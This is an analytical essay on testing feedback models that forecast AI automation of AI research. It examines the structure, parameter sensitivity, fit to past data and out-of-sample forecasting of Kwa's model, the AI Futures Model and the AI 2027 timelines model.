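Kwa does not find the infinite result so implausible, because developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and within months develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute. Both this view and the alternative are hard to check. Lowering the weight on labour from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit for mild complements from about 100 to about 3,000.

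Kwa's other reply is more convincing. Kwa argues that the ratio of labour to compute doesn't change enough for the choice to matter much, and estimates that it changes 10- to 100-fold, with the largest changes in the fastest scenarios.

Kwa's model also contains the reverse case, since labour per task goes to infinity as AI approaches full automation. Kwa stops each run at 99.9999% automation for numerical stability. By then labour is a million times more productive, but the labour exponent of 0.21 limits the resulting speedup in research to about 18 times.

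The AI Futures Model's most influential assumption is also based on an extreme case. The AI Futures Project expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would mean an infinite time horizon. A horizon that grows exponentially never becomes infinite, so the forecasters prefer a curve in which each doubling is easier than the last. This argument supports some departure from exponential growth, but it doesn't show when the departure begins or how large it is.

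### What lies outside the boundary

In a boundary test, the modeller checks whether the model itself generates the quantities that matter for its purpose, and whether adding something omitted from the model changes its behaviour. For example, a study of whether software progress could accelerate on fixed compute can reasonably omit chip factories, but a forecast of when AI will automate research has to include whatever might slow the supply of chips, or at least justify an assumed path for that supply.

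The AI Futures Model has no separate variable for data and implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would delay the Automated Coder a little, at least if AI-generated data is a poor substitute for other data. The model gives a 43% probability of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model also leaves out AI's effects on chips and the wider economy. Even a model with 33 parameters may therefore need manual corrections for missing loops, and these two corrections point in opposite directions.

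Both this model and Kwa's omit public opposition and regulation. These could form a balancing loop, in which more capable AI causes more harm or alarm, voters demand limits, and the limits slow development. The loop would probably be weak while AI did little and strengthen as automation became visible, which is when the models predict the fastest progress. A modeler can estimate the effect of a limit by manually lowering compute growth in the model, but this doesn't test whether faster progress would have brought the limit sooner.

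### Switching off one loop at a time

One of Sterman's tests is to delete an assumption and see whether the model then behaves strangely. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, argue that this is a better way to choose variables than testing each equation statistically. Sterman reports that they generated data from a known model and found that moderate measurement error could make real causes look statistically insignificant. Much of the data on AI research is estimated, so a statistical test could easily reject a loop that exists.

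The same method shows which link produces a forecast. The table uses Kwa's equations, sets each uncertain input to the middle of its range, and holds one quantity at a time at its January 2026 level. The dates are approximate.

| Quantity held fixed | AI can do 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| Human labour | Mid-2033 |
| Uplift from AI | Late 2033 |
| Compute | After 2100 |

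Removing the feedback from AI to research delays the forecast date by less than a year. The feedback makes research more than twice as fast by early 2033, but most of that speedup comes too late to change the date much. Without compute growth, AI can still do only about 94% of research tasks in 2100. In this model, the date therefore depends mainly on the compute path, which Kwa specifies in advance, rather than on the feedback.

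The AI Futures Project has published a comparison of its model with the earlier one that accompanied *AI 2027*. At Lifland's median parameter values, the predicted date for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that milestone, and about one came from adding experiment compute to the model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, and new parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon, added one more.

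Part of the two-year correction came from a structural mistake. The old model implicitly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the growth rate of software forever. In the Jones equation, this amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. Comparing this assumption with the economic evidence on research productivity would have revealed the mistake before anyone looked at a forecast. The forecasters also found a programming bug that exaggerated the uplift from intermediate AI systems. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than the new evidence did.

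### Varying one parameter

Once the structure seems reasonable, a modeller can vary the parameters to see how much the forecast changes. According to Kwa, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. These dates come from the December 2025 version, before coding uplift became the main anchor.

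A simple calculation shows why the parameter has such a large effect. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes five months, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.1 | 6.6 years | 24 years |

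Ten doublings increase the horizon about a thousandfold, which is nearly the gap between Kokotajlo's one month and 100 years. Requiring a horizon a thousand times longer adds only a year if doublings get easier, but more than 17 years if they get harder. Varying the required horizon alone would therefore make it look unimportant or decisive, depending on how the model sets the change in doubling difficulty.

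When Kokotajlo replaced the preferred accelerating trend with an exponential one, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the exponential trend gave 2030. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should stay the same, because changing the trend changes what a given time horizon means, and therefore how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

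Barlas recommends asking whether the real system would be as sensitive as the model. Kwa thinks that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter and that more direct measures, such as uplift, would give tighter estimates. If Kwa is right, much of the 21-year range comes from using the time horizon as the measure.

Zagonel and Corbet distinguish changes in a model's numbers from changes in its general behaviour. They note that system dynamics modellers usually expect behaviour to change rarely, because systems with many feedbacks tend to be resilient. Models of AI takeoff are different because many plausible values lie near the threshold for acceleration. With Lifland's median values, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research uplift take 20% longer than the last after full automation, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. The real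 system may be just as sensitive, since a loop slightly above the threshold eventually behaves very differently from one slightly below it.

In Kwa's smaller model, even the two most influential parameters, β and 1/*v*, move the date much less. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation alone pushes the median past 2036 only if AI needs more than 37 times the effective compute to go from doing half the tasks to 73% of them. Labour's share has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly, so shifting weight between them barely changes the total.

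Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This exception matters because Kwa's sensitivity analysis never varies compute growth. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2026, with everything else at the middle of its range, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2038. A forecaster who thinks power shortages, weak revenue or regulation could plausibly cause such a slowdown has little reason to rely on the narrow range in Kwa's results.

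### Sampling all the parameters together

Changing one parameter at a time misses the effects of changing several together, so most modellers also run a Monte Carlo analysis, which consists of many simulations with randomly chosen values. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides one for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with 10,000 sets of parameters. It also includes a version with more aggressive assumptions about the compute needed to automate all tasks, because the results depend on the ranges the values are drawn from as well as on the equations.

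Kwa draws each parameter independently, so a run can combine values that are plausible individually but together imply an implausible history. For example, a run could start in January 2026 with AI able to automate half of research tasks and with 1/*v* at 4.2. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year, AI would already have been able to automate 35% of tasks in January 2025, but Kwa writes that automation was minimal before 2025. A run that starts at 25% with 1/*v* at 1.5 implies about 6% in January 2025, which fits Kwa's account much better.

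The values of β raise a similar problem. Ignoring any increase in uplift, the model's initial growth in labour and compute could sustain fivefold annual algorithmic progress if β were about 0.5, but only about 2.2-fold if β were 1. A run that combines β = 1 with fivefold progress therefore begins with a sharp slowdown. That could be right if research effort had recently been growing much faster, but the sampler includes such runs without checking whether it had. Since β is one of the two most influential parameters, ruling out combinations that conflict with past data could change the forecast considerably.

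The AI Futures Project instead builds some correlations into its simulations, such as one between how quickly AI's coding improves and how quickly its research taste improves. In 17% of all runs, and 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the feedback through taste is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model, so early automation tends to go with fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo isn't sure this relationship is right, because if automation comes late, developers will have far more compute by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. Treating parameters as independent also requires a judgement, since it assumes that knowing one value doesn't help predict another.

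### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The number of parameter pairs that could be correlated grows much faster than the number of parameters. Kwa's model has 8 inputs, which form 28 pairs, while the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which form 528. Nobody has data on most of those pairs. Trying three values for every parameter gives 6,561 combinations in Kwa's model and more than 5 quadrillion in the AI Futures Model, so a sample of the AI Futures Model's combinations covers only a tiny fraction of them.

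Kwa nevertheless considers the larger model's detail admirable and somewhat necessary. Detail can make a model more accurate, but also more likely to overfit and harder to understand. Estimating how quickly superintelligence might follow an Automated Coder requires some version of the larger model's treatment of research taste, even though there is little evidence for its parameters.

People can trace the smaller model's date for near-complete automation to a few assumptions, which is an advantage. However, the model seems robust partly because it leaves things out. Kwa's result isn't sensitive to the time horizon because the model doesn't use one, and the uncertainty about how capability becomes useful work becomes uncertainty about *v*. This is still an improvement if it is easier to measure *v* from trials and records of real work than to use them to establish what horizon an Automated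 Coder needs.

Both models predict extensive automation around the early 2030s, and Kwa takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement suggests that much of the larger model's extra detail has little effect on the predicted date. It is much weaker evidence that the date is right. Kwa's inputs come partly from other AI forecasting models, and the compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, so a mistake in that path would affect both models.

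### What passing the tests establishes

If a model passes these tests, its equations balance, it does not produce nonsense at extreme values, and the modeller knows which assumptions drive the result. Passing supports conditional claims, such as that a compute slowdown would delay automation by years in Kwa's model, but it does not show that the assumed compute path is likely.

Models with different structures can also fit the same evidence. Kwa assumes that AI never automates the last task, while the AI Futures Project assumes that it can. Nothing now known about AI research contradicts either assumption, and the choice makes little difference while people still do much of the work. Evidence from laboratories where AI does nearly all the coding could help decide between them.

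A Monte Carlo analysis doesn't include this kind of uncertainty unless the modeller also varies the equations. To allow for unknown errors, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had moved the earlier model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason. The size of such an adjustment is a judgement, but a modeller who makes none assumes that the equations are complete.

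A model that passes these checks must still fit the historical data, which Sterman considers a necessary but weak test. The test is weaker than usual for the research loop, because a model could fit pre-2025 data well with that loop switched off.

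## Judging a fit to past data

The 13 reasoning models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026 lie very close to a straight line, and just as close to a curve that goes to infinity at the start of 2031. The table compares three curves fitted to Epoch AI's scores. The accelerating ones have the form a + b/(T − t), where *T*, the date the curve reaches infinity, is chosen in advance, so every curve has two fitted numbers. The second column gives R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve explains.

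| Curve | R² | Score at start of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.979 | 170 | 184 | 198 |
| Infinite on 1 January 2031 | 0.980 | 176 | 209 | 277 |
| Infinite on 1 July 2029 | 0.976 | 179 | 234 | 513 |

An R² that is 0.001 higher is not a good reason to prefer the second curve. The data cover only 21 months, and a gentle bend looks much like a straight line over a period that short.

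### Why rising series are easy to fit

Most of the variation in a rising series is the rise itself, so almost any other rising series will fit it closely. The straight line in the table contains no information about AI apart from a starting score and a slope. Anything else that grew steadily over those 21 months would give the same R², even if it had nothing to do with AI. Economists call a match between unrelated series a spurious regression. Related series can also match by coincidence. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, although their theory does not require this.

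The 13 models also provide less evidence than 13 independent measurements would. Epoch AI includes a model only if it beats the previous best, so the series can never fall. Ten of the 13 come from OpenAI, and each new model builds on methods from earlier ones. The time-horizon series has a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project describes it as a single noisily measured trend that joins three benchmarks with different properties.

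Adjustable parameters can hide wrong inputs. Suppose a modeller explains the scores by training compute alone. The best fit gives 12.9 points per e-fold increase in compute if the modeller assumes that compute grew threefold a year, and 7.9 points if the modeller assumes sixfold growth. R² is 0.979 in both cases because the fitted effect of compute changes to offset any error in the growth rate.

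A harder test is to explain changes in the growth rate. Between successive record-holders, the annualized rise in the index varied from under 2 points to more than 50, and a straight line explains none of this variation. Much of it is noise, since the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. But a model that predicted even part of the variation, for example from the dates when laboratories received new chips, would have better support than one that matched only the general rise.

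Statistical significance does not solve the problem either. The appendix to *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a preprint, relates the benchmark scores of 131 models to their training compute. Compute explains only 5% of the variation, yet the preprint treats the significant coefficient as strong evidence that compute causes better performance. Compute surely does improve performance, but this regression cannot establish that, because models trained with more compute also tend to use newer algorithms. The preprint then calculates that doubling performance would take about 50,000 times the compute, or 78 times in a smaller sample of recent models. Both calculations ignore the 100% limit on benchmark scores. The average score in the full sample is already 52%, so no amount of compute could double it.

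### Splitting the error into three parts

A single number such as R² also conceals what kind of error a model makes. The economist Henri Theil devised a way to split the error, which Sterman recommends for feedback models. If *S* is the simulated series and *A* the actual one, the mean squared error is

(mean of S − mean of A)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) · s_S · s_A

where s_S and s_A are the standard deviations of the two series and *r* is the correlation between them. The first term is bias, a difference in average level. The second is unequal variation, which is large when the simulated series rises too steeply or not steeply enough. The last is unequal covariation, meaning that the two series do not move together from point to point.

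Suppose a capability index rises by 6 points a year for five years, and three models try to reproduce it.

| | Scores in years 1 to 5 | Mean squared error | Bias | Unequal variation | Unequal covariation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 130, 136, 142, 148, 154 | | | | |
| Model A | 133, 139, 145, 151, 157 | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 124, 133, 142, 151, 160 | 18 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model C | 133, 133, 142, 145, 157 | 7.2 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

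Model B has a perfect correlation with the actual series, while model C's is only 0.95. But model B is the worst basis for a forecast, because it grows by 9 points a year instead of 6. If both trends continue, it will be 21 points too high in year 10. Model A will still be 3 points too high, which a modeller can correct by changing the starting level. Model C matches the trend and misses only the irregularities, which matter little for a long-run forecast.

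For a series that grows exponentially, the modeller should apply the formula to the logarithms of the values. Without logarithms, the latest models would determine nearly the whole result, because a 10% error in a 16-hour time horizon is 96 minutes, which is more than the entire horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The decomposition is not very informative when applied to the data used for fitting. Least squares, the usual method, sets the bias to zero and makes unequal variation small whenever the correlation is high. For each of the three curves fitted to Epoch AI's scores, over 99% of the error is unequal covariation. That looks like the harmless pattern of model C, even though the curves' projections for 2029 differ by more than 300 points. The decomposition is more useful for a period or a quantity that the modeller did not use in fitting.

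### A population curve that ended in November 2026

The best-known warning about such curves concerns human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They reasoned that people in a larger population can cooperate better against natural dangers, so the growth rate rises with population. They fitted this idea to estimates covering about 2,000 years and obtained

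N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The formula fits the historical estimates well and gives an infinite population on the date in the title. In early October 2026, it gives more than 1.5 trillion people. The actual number is about 8.3 billion.

The formula continued to look good for decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, about 5% below the actual 5.3 billion. But it gives a growth rate of 2.7% for that year, when the actual rate was about 1.8% and had been falling since the 1960s. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure long before it appeared in the totals. The feedback had weakened because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, and the equation had no variable for that choice.

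David Roodman returned to such curves in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He put random shocks into the growth equation, so that each shock changes the level from which later growth starts. An ordinary curve fit treats each departure from the curve as an isolated error, as if a plague in one century had no effect on the next. Roodman's method accounts for the dependence between successive data points, and it produces a range of dates for infinite output instead of a single one, with a median of 2047. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and shows that adding natural resources to the model can turn an explosion into a collapse.

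An accelerating fit to past data can show that a reinforcing loop was operating, but it is weak evidence about levels that nobody has observed. Ord makes a similar point about elasticities.

### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, used an accelerating curve for AI to estimate when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With a superhuman coder, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

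The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the next doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs is 10 years, and Jurkovic's is 1.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady exponential growth, 45% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one in which each takes 10% more. The simulation also speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research. Both forecasters' median date for a superhuman coder was in 2027.

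The doubling times of the accelerating curve add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, even if AI does not speed up any research. The starting horizon hardly affects when the curve reaches Lifland's 10 years (20,000 working hours). Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 37 months. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only tasks of 0.9 seconds, a thousandth of the real figure, it would take about 42 months. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more, and the April 2025 model treated that 10% as exact. With 5%, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, and with 15%, in September 2027.

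In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* recounts titotal's argument that the accelerating curve had too much weight and too little justification. Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, a check called a backcast, and found that it did not match the earlier time horizons or any plausible history of AI's help with research.

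Much of the mismatch came from a programming error. In an example Lifland and Jurkovic later added to their write-up, AI multiplies research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. They meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The program interpolated the whole factor and got 3.06. A backcast would have exposed the error without any new data. If the model is run back from 2025 by a quarter of the distance to the superhuman coder, the intended formula gives 1.03, but the program's formula gives 0.66, which would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down by a third. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024.

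Correcting this error alone moved the median date about 9 months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

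### What the backcast shows about the curve

After the correction, the accelerating curve matches history better than the exponential one. If we ignore AI's small contribution to research before 2025, the accelerating curve implies about 9 doublings in the previous six years, or one every 7.9 months on average, close to the 7.5 months METR measured. An exponential curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies 16 doublings, which would put the horizon in early 2019 at about 0.014 seconds instead of roughly one second. In Theil's terms, most of the exponential curve's error would be bias and unequal variation, because it rises too steeply and so lies too low in earlier years.

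The AI Futures Project reports the same pattern, but its forecasters had not tested the backcast before publishing and say they were lucky that it looks so good. A match that nobody tuned for is somewhat better evidence than one produced by fitting. But the comparison uses only the average growth over six years, and an exponential curve with a doubling time of 7.5 months would match that average too.

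The forecasters defend the accelerating curve mainly with conceptual arguments, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. One argument, discussed in the previous section, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Another is that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks depends more on general skills for managing long projects than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks does. Long tasks share these skills, so an AI that acquires them should improve on many lengths at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a related argument about software tasks whose results are easy to check. If an AI can keep noticing its mistakes and recovering from them, a longer task need not be much harder. Redwood Research believes that horizons on these tasks are already growing faster than exponentially.

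These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they do not show that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the acceleration had begun by March 2025. The AI Futures Project agrees with titotal that many curves fit the past data and lead to very different forecasts. A forecaster must therefore weight the curves mostly by judgement about how AI works, and should say so.

In their preferred method, Lifland and Jurkovic also fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. On this fit, AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, during 2026. They had to assume a ceiling of about 2, because early points on an S-curve contain little information about where it will level off. With an assumed ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. The forecasters then supplied their own ranges for the date. Jurkovic's ran from August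 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. The reply acknowledges problems with how the method combined its parts. Titotal also found, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, that a curve shown to the public did not match the one in the simulations. When judging a fit, it therefore helps to check first that the program behind the forecast uses the fitted curve.

The two sides disagree most about what to do with such a model. Titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong conceptual or empirical support, and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland says some decisions depend on a date whether or not anyone calculates it. A student who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for a career that AI might disrupt, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AI is far away. *The practical value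 of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident. Lifland is right that refusing to forecast does not avoid the decision. This justifies making some estimate, but it gives no extra support to the particular dates that the April 2025 model produced.

### Two causes for the same trend

Whitfill and colleagues explain METR's steady trend with a very different structure. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the Jones equation with experiment compute as the only research input. If training and experiment compute grow together at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate, so

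growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. Steady growth in compute therefore produces steady growth in the horizon, as METR observed from 2019 to 2025. A software-only explosion is impossible in this model because neither human nor AI labour affects the pace of research. Whitfill and colleagues state this openly as an assumption and call it contestable. The successful fit therefore cannot count as evidence against such an explosion.

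A model in which research labour drives algorithmic progress could fit the same history. The table uses their estimates of 0.45 for γ and 1.27 e-folds of algorithmic progress a year, with training compute growing by 1.37 e-folds a year. In the labour model, which is illustrative, research labour keeps growing at its old rate.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time of the horizon, 2019–2025 | If compute growth halves | If compute growth stops |
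|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 7 months | 14 months | Growth fades away |
| Research labour | 7 months | 9.5 months | 15 months |

The first column can't show which model is right, even if METR adds many more months of steady growth to it, because a mixture of labour and compute would also fit. An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues shows that their main equation keeps its form if labour and compute grow at similar rates. As with the return to research, only data from a period when the two inputs grow at different rates could distinguish between the explanations.

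Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their theory, that γ stays constant. They fitted one common slope to 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's size suited its amount of training data. This is better evidence than a match between two trends over time, because it compares models that use the same algorithms. But the gains level off somewhat at the top, and, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the result does not favour their model over others in which γ is constant. In particular, it does not show whether labour or compute produced the algorithms.

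The choice of structure makes a large difference to forecasts, even when they start from the same data. Whitfill and colleagues and the *AI 2027* model both use METR's time-horizon data. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Under those projections, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by 7 years. The accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model reaches month-long tasks at 80% reliability in mid-2027, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

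### Checking a number that the fit did not use

A modeller can get more from past data by using the model to calculate something that played no part in the calibration. For example, suppose a model of the research loop takes its growth rates from studies of algorithms and compute. Those rates also imply how fast the Epoch Capabilities Index should rise. If an e-fold of effective compute adds 6.5 points, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the index should rise by

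6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 6.5 × (1.10 + 1.50) ≈ 17 points a year

If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the result is about 25 points. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier analysis gave about 15.

This calculation uses published estimates. It assumes that an e-fold has the same effect whether it comes from algorithms or compute, that the effect is constant as models improve, and that training compute kept growing at its earlier rate after 2024. The AI Futures Project considers a constant effect the best guess for this index. The check is not completely independent, because the 6.5 comes from a line that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to scores on the same index.

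The check still rules out some combinations of inputs. The best score rose by 26 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slower assumption predicts a rise of 29 points, within the uncertainty of the two scores. The faster one predicts 43, far outside that uncertainty. A model that uses 6.5 points per e-fold, tenfold algorithmic progress a year and 4.5-fold compute growth a year therefore has at least one wrong input.

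The check does not show which input is wrong. With a slope of 3.7 points per e-fold, tenfold algorithmic progress would match Epoch AI's 14 points exactly, and the Llama 3.1 family suggests a slope of about 3.5. If the modeller had fitted the slope to the index, either rate of algorithmic progress would have matched it perfectly and the conflict would not have appeared.

Even the slower set of assumptions predicts faster progress than that of the earlier AI models without reasoning, whose scores rose by only 6 points a year. A model with constant growth rates and a constant slope can match the recent period or the earlier one, but not both.

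## Testing a model on data it has not seen

A modeller who has seen both the fitting period and the test period can add a parameter that bends the curve between them, and the fit will improve whether or not the parameter corresponds to anything real. The modeller cannot do this when the model has to forecast data produced after it was finished. Feedback models of AI are new and have faced only a few such tests.

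### Setting up the test

The modeller first freezes the equations, the parameter values and the code, and saves a copy of the data because historical series change. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered time horizons it had published in January. An index like the ECI is fitted to all scores at once, so new scores can change old models' values.

A backtest simulates forecasting with old data, for example by fitting a model to 2019–2023 and forecasting 2024–2026. It gives an answer immediately, but the modeller already knows what happened. Someone who knows that reasoning models arrived in September 2024 may include a term for them that nobody would have thought of in 2023. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem.

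The forecast should be for a date when rival models differ by more than the measurement error. The straight line in the previous section and the curve that becomes infinite at the start of 2031 differ by 6 ECI points at the start of 2027 and by 25 a year later. Because scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, a single score in early 2027 would barely distinguish the two models, but one in early 2028 should do so easily.

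The modeller should also choose the score in advance. A simple one is 1 minus the model's mean squared error divided by that of a plain trend line. If the model typically misses by 3 points and the trend line by 4, the score is 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. A negative score means the trend line predicted better. The score also depends on which trend line is chosen. Epoch AI compared seven shapes for capability trends, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one bend, and an exponential. If a feedback model predicts better than the straight line but worse than the line with one bend, its extra assumptions aren't yet justified.

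A forecast can be wrong because of its inputs or its mechanism. Suppose a model forecasts that an index will rise by 15 points in a year, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold. The index rises by only 12, and compute grows threefold. The modeller then reruns the same equations, without refitting them, using the actual compute. If the result is 12.5, the wrong compute assumption caused 2.5 points of the error, and the equations or noise caused the other half point. If the index had instead risen by 15, the original forecast would have looked perfect, but the rerun would still give 12.5, showing that the compute error had cancelled an error from the equations or noise. The rerun tests only the mechanism, because it uses compute data that did not exist on the forecast date.

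### Why older data cannot test the research loop

Kwa wanted to backtest the eight-parameter model on data from before 2026. The note for METR concludes that this is probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about AI automating AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

A backtest could reveal little about the labour exponent. If AI can do 6% of research tasks, the uplift is 1/(1 − 0.06), or 1.06. With Kwa's middle value of 0.21 for the exponent, AI makes research 1.3% faster. If the exponent were three times as large, research would be 4% faster. No historical series is accurate enough to distinguish these two speedups. A backtest could still check how progress responds to compute, or how quickly ideas get harder to find.

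Uplift since 2025 offers a better test. To estimate the model's parameters, Kwa suggests comparing older AI models with newer ones, repeating uplift studies over time, and grading recordings of real coding sessions for success and difficulty. A modeller could instead fit the model to the earlier results and test it on the later ones.

Kwa's ranges are too wide for this to be a severe test yet, since they imply an uplift between 1.5 and 4.6 in October 2026. Kokotajlo's simpler rule from August 2026 is easier to refute. If uplift was 2 at that time and uplift minus one doubles every five months, coding uplift should be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. The test would work only if somebody measured uplift the same way each time.

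### How published forecasts have done

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI (AI that can do all cognitive tasks) in 2040. Running the same equations with updated inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changes to the inputs can easily produce a shift of this size. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, lowering the training requirement from 10^36 to 10^33 FLOP brings the date forward by three years. Since only the inputs changed, any error in the original date came mainly from them. This does not show that the equations are correct, because the people who updated the inputs already knew how fast AI had progressed.

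Epoch AI has checked its projections of how many AI models will exceed given amounts of training compute. This check also concerns inputs, so even a perfect result would support only the compute path that a feedback model starts from.

Readers can directly score the forecast from the April 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027* because the model's starting values were public. The table extends the model's starting time horizon of 15 minutes along three curves, without any speed-up from AI research, and compares the results with METR's three-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. All horizons are at 80% reliability.

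| Curve from March 2025 | Horizon in April 2026 | Shortfall, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 54 minutes | 1.7 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 111 minutes | 0.7 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 141 minutes | 0.3 |

All three forecasts predicted progress that was too slow, though the accelerating curve came closest. Most of its advantage over the long-run trend comes from its 4.5-month starting value, which a forecaster could have chosen without believing in acceleration. Mythos Preview was also unusually strong for its date, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

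Overall, AI progress has been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted, though the gap has narrowed. The AI Futures Project's successive gradings put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then 75%, then 70% to 90%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen in about March 2028, and at 90%, in about late May 2027. This calculation is crude because in a feedback model a delay in one step also slows the research that leads to the next. The forecasters are also grading their own scenario and have to judge how to weigh different kinds of predictions.

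### The precedent of World3

System dynamics has a much longer record of such comparisons. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used World3, a successor to Forrester's world model, to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources up to 2100. In its standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century and is followed by collapse. In 2008 Graham Turner compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run matched best. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with four scenarios and later data. The two that fitted best were a version of the standard run with more natural resources, which ends in collapse, and a scenario with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

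The usual objection is that the scenarios hardly differ until about 2020. Thirty years of agreement in the growth phase is therefore evidence about World3's account of growth, but little evidence about the balancing loops that are supposed to end that growth. Herrington also used a version of the model that its developers had revised for a 2004 edition, by which time they had already seen much of the data.

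Models of AI takeoff likewise diverge mainly in the years when AI takes over the research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Data on those later years began to appear in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining that data. They held about fifteen interviews and saw figures on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

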